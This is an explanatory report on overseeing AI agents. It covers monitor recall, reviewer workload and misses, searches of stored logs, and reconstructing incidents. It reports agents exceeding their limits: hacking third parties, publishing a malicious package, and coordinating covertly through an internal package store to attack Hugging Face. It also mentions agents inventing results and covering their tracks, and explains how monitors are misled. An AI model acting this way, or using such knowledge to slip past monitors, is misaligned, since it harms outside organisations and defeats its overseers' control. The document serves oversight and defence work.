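In March, OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is some evidence about recall, but it doesn't establish a recall of 100 percent, because employees report only what they notice, and a problem that is obvious to a busy engineer is probably obvious to a monitor too.

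Suppose 100 sessions go wrong. In 20 of them, the agent deletes a file that somebody needs, and employees report all 20. In the other 80, the agent reads data it had no reason to open, and nobody notices. A monitor that flags all 20 deletions and 10 of the unreported cases catches everything the employees reported, but its recall is only 30 percent. Agreement with employee reports is a fair estimate of recall only if the reported sessions are as hard to detect as the unreported ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed in real traffic.

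A random sample of unflagged sessions avoids this problem, because a session's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed something wrong. At the example firm, the rules flag 3,000 of the 60,000 sessions in a 30-day month. Suppose careful review finds 30 bad sessions among those 3,000. The firm also reviews a random 5 percent of the other 57,000, or 2,850 sessions, and finds two more bad ones. Each sampled session represents 20, so the rules probably missed about 40 bad sessions. Their estimated recall is 30 out of 70, or 43 percent. An estimate based on two sessions is very rough, but it is a much better guide to whether the rules need improving than a clean record of employee reports.

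People couldn't read the whole sample, since 2,850 sessions at a little over eight minutes each would take nearly 400 hours. The firm can have a model read the sessions first, as OpenAI does with its 5 percent, but this would nearly double the $63 daily cost of that stage. People would then see only the missed incidents that the model recognised, so if the rules and the model both overlook the same kind of incident, the estimated recall will be too high.

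A person should therefore read a smaller random sample of the sessions that the model cleared, from both the flagged and unflagged groups, and of the cases that the investigating model closed. The firm also needs to keep sampling after it adds a rule for each miss, because the old estimate describes the old rules. Rare failures may take months to appear in a sample, and OpenAI cautions that findings from one workload may not apply to another. If the ticket-sorting agent gains access to email, the firm can no longer infer much about upcoming sessions from last month's estimate of its screener's recall.

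## Calculating the review workload and what reviewers miss

The people who review a screener's alerts have limited time and make mistakes of their own. The example firm can calculate the hours its alerts will take from a few assumptions, but it has to test its reviewers to learn how often they are wrong.

If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each session, reviewing all 2,000 would take 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight hours each, weekends included. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of whether industrial agents invent information, reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per session, so 15 is a reasonable figure for a brief review. But a session at the example firm produces about 1.25 MB of new text, or roughly 230,000 words, which would take more than 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, a reviewer can read less than 2 percent of it in 15 minutes.

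*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures by search agents, examined sessions about a fifth as long and still found it "prohibitively slow" to read them from end to end without guidance. Instead, a model proposed the places where each session might have gone wrong, and people checked those places against the full record. The example firm's reviewers would have to work in much the same way, starting from the entries that the screener flagged.

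### Alerts, hours and precision

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is bad, far fewer than in the earlier sampling example, and treat all the automated stages as one screener with a recall of 90 percent. The firm then has 0.2 bad sessions a day, or 73 a year, and the screener flags 0.18 of them a day. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 20 of the harmless sessions. Reviewers get about 20 alerts a day, which take five hours, and only 0.9 percent of those alerts are real. That percentage is the screener's precision:

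precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of sessions that are bad, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate.

| Bad sessions | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Reading a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 20.2 | 5 hours | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 33 minutes | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 21.8 | 5 hours 27 minutes | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 57 minutes | 47% |

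Harmless sessions outnumber bad ones so heavily that the workload depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If that rate is 1 percent, a tenfold increase in bad sessions would add only 24 minutes of reading a day, so the firm can't conclude from a steady workload that the number of incidents is steady. With perfect recall, the firm would find seven more bad sessions a year, but precision would rise only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent.

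For the same reason, a screener's precision in a test is a poor guide to its precision at the firm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a lightweight statistical detector on agents that claimed success after failing a task. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of sessions, it caught 72 percent of these false successes, and half of its flags were correct. The strongest language model judge caught only 13 percent with the same number of flags. The detector's figures imply that about 7 percent of the test sessions were false successes. At the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector would give the example firm about 107 false alarms a day, and only one alert in roughly 750 would be real.

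Alerts also arrive in bursts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that people had to read, they would need 100 weeks at that pace, although the company could probably speed up in an emergency.

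The example firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a faulty software update produces 500 extra alerts while the usual 20 a day keep arriving. Reviewers with time for 24 alerts a day need 125 days to clear the backlog, and if they have time for only 20, they never clear it. Grouping alerts by cause lets reviewers close hundreds with one decision, but they should first read a random sample from each group, because any group could include a real incident.

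### What a random sample can find

If a share p of all sessions is bad, a session picked at random has a probability of 1 − p of being harmless. The probability that n sessions are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of seeing at least one bad session is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 session in 1,000, the firm needs to review about 3,000 sessions. The chance of missing the problem in n sessions is 0.999^n, which falls below 0.05 at 2,995 sessions. For rare problems, the number needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of sessions affected, so a 1-in-10,000 problem takes about 30,000 sessions.

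Suppose a reviewer spends five hours a day reading 20 random sessions. They will find one of the firm's bad sessions about every 500 working days, or two years. If they spent the same five hours a day on the screener's alerts, they would find one every five or six days. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad session they read. If they recognise only half, they have to read twice as many random sessions to find the same number.

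Random sampling is therefore poor at finding rare incidents but good at finding common problems that no rule describes. If a poisoned documentation page affects 1 percent of sessions, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including an affected session, and reading the sample takes three working weeks at 20 sessions a day. If reviewers spend 750 hours reading 3,000 random sessions and find no problems, the firm can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions have a problem they would recognise.

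A firm also needs random samples to estimate its screener's recall. *Counsel* (2026) collects human judgments about models that grade agents' work. It can't provide a recall estimate because, to save effort, people read only sessions in which a model had flagged at least one error.

The firm can improve its odds of finding a bad session by sampling riskier agents more heavily. Suppose 200 of the daily sessions belong to agents that can change permissions or send data out, and half of all bad sessions come from this group. Then 1 in 2,000 of these sessions is bad, and reading 20 of them a day would turn up a bad one about every 100 days. The firm should still read a few sessions from the other agents, and it has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling before it estimates anything about all 2,000 sessions.

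### Reading time and summaries

The review workload grows in proportion to reading time. If fuller logs triple the average review from 15 to 45 minutes, the 20 daily alerts take 15 hours instead of five. A firm that doesn't hire more reviewers will get through only a third of its queue. Unless it can rank the alerts reliably, its reviewers will read only 30 percent of bad sessions, down from 90 percent. The firm would then have more detail for investigating incidents but would notice fewer of them.

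The remedy is to store everything but show the reviewer a summary first. If the summary takes three minutes to read, and one alert in five also needs the full 45-minute review, the average alert takes 12 minutes and the queue takes four hours.

A summary can omit the decisive step. A model might summarise the sub-agent's session as "inspected three configuration files and found where the test gets its settings", which is accurate but doesn't mention that one of those files contained a live database password. The reviewer then closes the alert, and nobody opens the stored transcript. If summaries omit the decisive step in a tenth of the bad sessions, reviewers may miss a tenth of the bad sessions that the screener caught. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated either its summarising step or the human review that follows.

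An ordinary program should therefore build the top of the summary from the metadata, with the same items every time:

- the task and who set it
- outside text that the agent read, with its source
- credential files that it opened and permissions that it used for the first time
- refused requests and human approvals
- everything that it sent out, with the destination and size
- changes to shared systems, permissions or logging
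- how the session ended and what is still running

If an item has no entries, the summary should show "none recorded" instead of omitting the item. A model can add a short account below the list, with links to the log entries. The fixed list doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what matters, but it can still omit a step that nobody thought to include. The monthly rereading of closed reviews should therefore include some that reviewers closed after reading only the summary.

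Some evidence suggests that a better display saves time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who used an agent's ordinary step-by-step record missed small but important errors. In a test with 12 participants, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But a literature review in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a display of this kind that improved people's confidence more than their accuracy. A firm that introduces summaries should measure missed incidents as well as time saved.

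### False alarms in security operations centres

Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks, have long dealt with low precision. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff in seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement, though it is close to the false positive rate in the example firm's queue, where precision is 0.9 percent. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, while another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

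For most of these alarms, the software had correctly matched activity to a rule, but the activity had a legitimate purpose. Staff called these alarms benign triggers. One SOC's customer sold drop tables, probably a kind of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because it might then miss a real attack.

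The distinction between benign triggers and false alarms also applies to agents. An agent that replaces expired passwords has to open credential files every night, which sets off alerts. If reviewers record those alerts as benign triggers, the firm can add an exception for that agent and those files. Recording them only as false alarms could lead somebody to weaken the rule for every agent. The exception should be narrow, since nobody will routinely review the activity it covers.

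Alahmadi and colleagues also warn that checking so many alarms can exhaust analysts and eventually stop them responding. Their example is the retailer Target, whose new security tool detected attackers' malware in 2013. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The study doesn't measure how many attacks tired analysts miss, however. The researchers recruited participants through managers, not at random, and they cite an earlier study in which SOC staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

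In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees which real alarms from their own SOC indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83 percent of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The remaining 17 percent includes both missed attacks and false alarms, so it can't serve as a miss rate for agent logs. The weak justifications are more relevant, because a later investigator can't rely on a correct verdict with a wrong reason. This finding supports the rule that every review record should include a reason and the evidence for it.

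### Missing what is rare

Even an attentive reviewer may overlook a bad session because bad sessions are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent and also spent less time on images without a tool.

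Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

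Bad sessions make up 0.01 percent of all sessions at the example firm, and screening raises their share to 0.9 percent in the review queue. This is close to the rate in the rarer condition of the experiment with tools. But reviewers have to recognise several kinds of incident. If one bad session in ten involves a planted memory note, those sessions make up only about 0.09 percent of the queue.

These miss rates don't apply directly to logs. A person can recognise a tool in an image at a glance, but a reviewer may have to compare two log entries to recognise a bad session. Reviewers also have 15 minutes per session and can search the text. They probably still tend to miss rare targets, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this tendency in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds that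 medical images stay in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of attention. Log entries also stay in view, but that alone evidently doesn't prevent misses.

Suppose the firm's reviewers miss 30 percent of the bad sessions they read. Of the 73 bad sessions a year, the screener misses about 7 and the reviewers would miss about 20 more, so the firm would gain more from better reviewing than from a better screener.

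Some of these misses come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond more quickly when targets are rare, and that they catch many of the resulting mistakes if they can correct them. The firm can let reviewers reopen anything they closed during the same shift. Other remedies have worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

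### Accepting the software's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secret instructions to favour 86 percent of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86 percent of the choices.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) is closer to alert review, because a model flagged possible faults and people accepted or rejected them. Five reviewers checked 120 AI-generated video advertisements. They accepted 75 percent of the model's findings about the product, although its precision was only 46 percent against labels from people who hadn't seen the findings. This suggests the reviewers accepted many wrong findings, but the model may also have found real faults that the other people overlooked. Taking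 more time didn't solve the problem of overlooked faults. Even in the longer reviews, people working without the model's findings marked only 35 percent of scenes as faulty, compared with 65 percent for the majority on the same advertisements.

Product faults in advertisements are very different from security events, so the percentages don't apply to log review. The mechanism could still apply, and it would be most dangerous when the software labels an event "probably harmless", because a reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms has little reason to question that label.

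Researchers who study agents face the same temptation. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 90 agent sessions with the automatic labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in a single step. This isn't an independent check, although the labels may well have been right. The reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* worked without seeing the model's verdict. Except for urgent alerts, the example firm should show reviewers which entries the screener flagged, but hide the screener's verdict and severity rating until they have written a provisional finding.

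### Experiments with agents' records

Researchers have run experiments on how people check agents' work, but no published experiment appears to have tested how well security staff find rare incidents in real agent logs. Pistillo and colleagues describe tests in which their organisation, Apollo Research, planted failures in agent sessions to see which ones Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors would miss. They know of no published test of the people who review those monitors' alerts.

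*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closest to the coding task. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects. The study recorded what they did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others misinterpreted evidence of the defect.

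These participants were supervising their own tasks, so they resemble the engineer more than an independent reviewer. They also encountered defects far more often than 1 time in 10,000. But the result is a good reason not to use a reviewer's confidence to decide which findings need a second look. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* reviews smaller studies that support the same conclusion. Four software engineers became less attentive as a task went on, and 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks rather than full review. In a long session, the decisive step may come after a reviewer's attention has faded.

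### Testing the reviewers

The firm can measure how well its reviewers detect bad sessions by adding known ones to the queue. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such tests and cite two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples without being told the correct results.

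Someone outside the review team should prepare the test sessions from past incidents and rehearsed attacks, change the names and dates, and keep a private list of which sessions are tests. The test sessions should go only into the review system, never into the audit trail, where a later investigator could mistake them for real ones. As soon as a reviewer reaches a decision, the software should reveal that the session was a test, before anyone revokes a real credential.

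The test sessions should contain varied incidents. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets with feedback helped people find rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted target was the same kind as the rare one. Reviewers whose test sessions contain only password thefts may get no better at recognising a note planted in an agent's memory.

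Two test sessions a week add up to 104 a year, which take 26 hours in total to review. If reviewers miss 30 out of 100 test sessions, their true miss rate is probably between 21 and 40 percent. If they miss 6 out of 20, it could be from 12 to 54 percent, which is too wide to compare individual reviewers. The firm should also track how many harmless sessions reviewers escalate, because a reviewer can catch every test by escalating every session.

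Adding test sessions directly to the review queue measures only how well the reviewers perform. To measure the whole process, the firm has to send some test sessions through the screener first. If the screener flags 90 percent of them and reviewers recognise 70 percent of those it flags, the process catches 63 percent of the test sessions.

The real miss rate may be higher than the rate measured in tests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also make bad sessions more common. The example firm's weekly queue of about 141 alerts contains an average of 1.3 bad sessions, so adding two test sessions more than doubles the share of alerts that are bad sessions.

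Nobody knows the right answer for real sessions in advance, so two people should read some of the same ones without seeing each other's findings. Reading one alert in ten twice would take about half an hour a day. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers didn't detect more cancers when test cases were inserted than when two people read each scan. Test sessions can therefore measure how well reviewers perform, but they don't replace a second reviewer.

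The percentage of sessions on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when almost all the sessions are harmless. Suppose each of them reads the same 200 sessions and marks four as bad, but they agree on only one of those. They still agree on 194 sessions, or 97 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

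Since each reviewer marks 2 percent of sessions as bad, they would agree on 96.08 percent of sessions by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* reports a kappa of 0.29 between a person and an automatic detector, which is similarly low because 75 of the 81 human labels were negative.

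How much reviewers agree depends on what they are asked. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed 88.4 percent of the time on whether an agent had completed its task, and about half of the agents had. Questions about conduct are harder. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) had people judge agents' sessions for unethical behaviour, sometimes from an incomplete record. These reviewers agreed less with each other than with labels from the model GPT-5-mini. A firm that compared its reviewers only with its screener could therefore get a reassuring score while the reviewers disagreed with each other.

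With two reviewers, it is also possible to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose reviewer A finds six real incidents, reviewer B finds five, and three are the same. B found three of A's six, so B probably finds about half of all incidents. Since B found five, this suggests a total of ten. Together they found eight, so they probably missed two. This works only if the reviewers miss incidents independently. If the same misleading summary caused both to miss an incident, the estimate is too low.

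A third person should settle each disagreement between reviewers and record its cause. More training won't help if the cause was a missing log field or an unclear severity scale.

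## Searching stored logs for incidents nobody noticed

Based on the figures above, the example firm's screener and reviewers together miss about 27 of its 73 bad sessions a year, but the records of those sessions may still be in storage. A lookback is a search of stored logs for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Unlike daily screening, it usually starts from a specific suspicion, so the firm can design the search around one kind of incident.

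### When a lookback is due

News of an incident at another organisation is one good reason to search stored logs. Anthropic began the first of the two lookbacks described below two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The example firm should also search its logs when a company that uses the same model, tool or testing partner reports an incident, because the fault may not be unique to that company.

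A firm should also search its stored logs when it finds a misconfiguration, since the fault may have been there for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use stopped safety classifiers from blocking anything on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. The same setting turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so a search of old alerts would have found nothing, and anyone looking for misuse afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

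The third reason to search stored logs is that the firm has a better screener. This search is the easiest to put off because nothing has visibly gone wrong. The firm can run the new screener on old logs, starting with the riskiest agents and the sessions due to be deleted soonest.

### The steps, at the example firm

Suppose the example firm discovers that a faulty network rule has let its agents reach the open internet for the past 90 days. It should first suspend log deletion, then work through six steps.

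1. **Define the population.** The firm lists every session that the fault could have affected, including sub-agents, crashed sessions and anything a partner ran. At 2,000 sessions a day, that is 180,000. If the model provider billed for enough calls to make 186,000, the firm has to find the other 6,000 before it searches.
2. **List the traces.** An agent that reached an outside system must have connected to an outside address, and the address will usually appear in a tool call or the network log. The agent may also have remarked on it in its reasoning, but the firm can't count on that.
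3. **Search broadly.** Cheap rules look for those traces in all 180,000 sessions. If they flag 5 percent, a model can read the 9,000 flagged transcripts for about $5,700, at the prices assumed earlier. Reading every transcript would cost $112,500.
4. **Review what the search flags.** People read the sessions that the model escalates and a random sample of those it clears.
5. **Test recall.** Someone outside the search team adds known incidents to the material, with the details changed, and counts how many the search finds.
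6. **Notify those affected.** The firm sends each organisation the times, addresses and account names it needs to find the activity in its own logs. It shouldn't wait until it can explain why the agent acted.

The order of the steps matters most at the beginning. The recall test will expose a poor list of traces, but it won't reveal that a session was left out of the population, and no later step can find that session.

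### Anthropic's search in July

Anthropic began its first search on Thursday 23 July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the evaluations, on Monday 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

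The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and the three incidents occurred in six of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and a seventh run.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded its user records and deleted an account | July |
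| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | July |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real | July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's data | August |

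All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it tried to abort seven more times before the session ended.

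The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so even a daily review could have caught some of them in progress. Nobody was checking. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The September account confirms that Anthropic had by then notified everyone affected, but it is unclear from that account whether the others had noticed anything. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident from its own transcripts.

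### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic had searched for the incidents with an AI agent so that it could disclose them quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate, and a scan of it revealed the January incident.

The wording of Anthropic's September account suggests that these transcripts were never in the group of 141,006 runs. That group consisted of runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, so selecting runs based on the same people's beliefs was likely to repeat the error. Network logs or the addresses in the tool results would have been a better basis for the selection.

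The missing set was discovered when the company had to prepare a collection for somebody else. Assembling records for an outsider requires checking whether they are complete, while a searcher can stop once the results look convincing. A firm can make this check earlier by having someone other than the searcher list the sessions and reconcile the list with another record.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, regardless of whether it believed their environments were connected to the internet. These included everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which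 would have taken people 2.3 million hours at 15 minutes each.

The choice of traces was sensible because it didn't depend on what the models wrote about their situation. Mythos 5 often called its surroundings a simulation, but the version of Opus 4.6 never did, so a search for remarks about simulations would have missed the January incident. The Opus model raised the possibility that it was attacking an unrelated third party in only 1 percent of its reasoning passages.

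The wider search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic found July's false tip to the Philadelphia police 19 days after it published the results of the wider search. The search may have excluded the session that produced the tip, missed it, or judged it less severe.

### Four out of four

The search found all four known incidents again, but four is too few to show that its recall is high. If the search catches a share r of all incidents, and each is equally likely to be caught, the chance that it finds all four is r⁴. That chance is 41 percent if recall is 80 percent, and about 5 percent if recall is 47 percent. The result therefore rules out only recalls below about 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the search could still be missing half of all incidents.

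| Known incidents, all found | Recall is probably above |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 80% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even 47 percent is too high, because it assumes that the four incidents were a random sample of all those in the logs. Three of them were the ones the first search was able to find. All four came from one partner's exercises and involved the same kind of fault, so a search that caught one was likely to catch the rest. If the search was bound to catch either all four or none, they count as only one test, and one success rules out only recalls below 5 percent. Anthropic also designed the wider search after studying all four, much as OpenAI expanded its monitors after studying the Hugging Face incident.

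If the search had missed any of the four known incidents, Anthropic would have known that something was wrong with it. Testing a search against known incidents can therefore reveal gross faults, such as a file format that the search program can't read, though it gives a poor estimate of how many unknown incidents remain.

A random sample also cannot rule out missed incidents at this scale. About 472 million transcripts went unflagged. By the same calculation as for the example firm's random sample, there could still be about 472,000 incidents after reviewers read 3,000 of these transcripts and found none, and about 470 after they read three million.

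A more varied set of test incidents would help more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover tracks. A company could build test sessions modelled on these cases and add them to the archive before searching it. Attempts to cover tracks are particularly important to include because Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, so those incidents provide no evidence of how well the search would find one that an agent had tried to hide. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

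### When the reviewing model believes the agent

A search of this size depends on a model's judgment at the review stage, and Anthropic's tests give some reason for concern about that judgment. The company ran one of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. This monitor was different from the system used in the September search. It was built mainly to detect sabotage and used Claude Opus 4.8 as its first stage.

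The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor assessed its actions as if this were true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning trace and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

Reviewers sometimes need to see the reasoning. In the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A lookback should therefore run the reviewing model twice, with and without the reasoning trace, and keep any session that either pass flags. This roughly doubles the cost of that stage, adding at most $5,700 for the example firm.

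Giving the reviewing model shorter extracts may also help. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself, and they judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1 percent of its actions. A reviewing model that reads the whole transcript in order may adopt the agent's interpretation.

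Recall means little without a false-positive rate, as a different monitor shows. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, and they flagged many actions that came before the models reached the internet. In a search of past hacking exercises, such a classifier would flag the seven runs that mattered along with nearly everything else.

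When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators found AI agents unreliable for this work but considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected any. A firm can reduce this risk by having a model from another developer review part of the same material.

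### Lookbacks by others

Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews, but few seem to have published enough about their methods to compare them closely. METR (2026), which runs its own evaluations, reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. A finding of no incidents is hard to assess until the organization publishes which runs it searched and what it looked for, particularly since Anthropic's first search also looked complete for several weeks.

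The investigation at OpenAI raises the problem of who decides which activity to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July and draws on six days at OpenAI's offices. The Indian Express reports that the agents' activity went on for two months, and that OpenAI set the terms and limited the scope to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. METR's stated dates span 18 days, which is longer than a week but less than a third of the two months. The investigators could examine the attack in detail, but they could not establish that nothing similar had happened earlier.

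METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about the company's use of AI in its research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR doesn't appear to have published findings from that investigation yet, so the claim that the logs contain no fifth incident of the same severity still rests on Anthropic's own search.

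## Reconstructing an incident from the logs

A search of old logs usually ends with a flagged session and a suspicion. Somebody then has to establish what the agent did, why it was able to do it, and whom it affected. At the example firm, that may mean reading two sessions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it meant more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the logs of a victim that didn't know whose agents it was dealing with. The same procedure suits both cases:

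1. Copy the logs, project files and settings before anyone shuts down or rebuilds a machine, and note the exact model version.
2. Fix the period to examine, starting well before the first visible harm.
3. Put the records from all capture points on one timeline.
4. Link each action to a session, an identity and a permission.
5. Find out what the agent had read before each important action.
6. Establish the effects, using records from the systems the agent acted on.
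7. Mark each statement in the findings as recorded, inferred or unknown.

Investigators should mark guesses as guesses from the first day, because once someone writes "the agent stole the answers" in a summary, colleagues will repeat it and few will remember that it began as a guess.

### The Hugging Face intrusion in outline

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws by running tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other. Some of their exercises could not be solved in the intended way.

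METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other in Artifactory, the internal store they installed software packages from. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about agents in its own systems on 27 June and 5 July, but the alert that led the company to the attack came only on 19 July.

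### Preserving evidence while stopping the agents

Shutting down an agent can destroy the evidence of what it did. Late on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from agents crashed Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report says that on 5 July responders took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. METR says the switch to a fresh copy on 6 July erased all the messages on the earlier board. Both accounts can be true if the new copy started empty while the old disk stayed in storage. But even preserved evidence may not reach investigators, and METR's investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

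While shutting out the intruding agents, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had been using as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that its reconstruction relied on those logs.

The model is also evidence, because investigators can run experiments on it. OpenAI stopped running the research model on 25 July and moved it to restricted storage. This was a reasonable precaution, but when METR's investigation began four days later, neither its investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could query the model to learn why it had acted as it did. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents. A firm that rents its model may lose access if the provider retires that version, so it should record the version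 and settings immediately and run any experiments within weeks.

### Choosing the period

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI's list of key events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory. It also includes the first note asking other agents for help, on 12 May.

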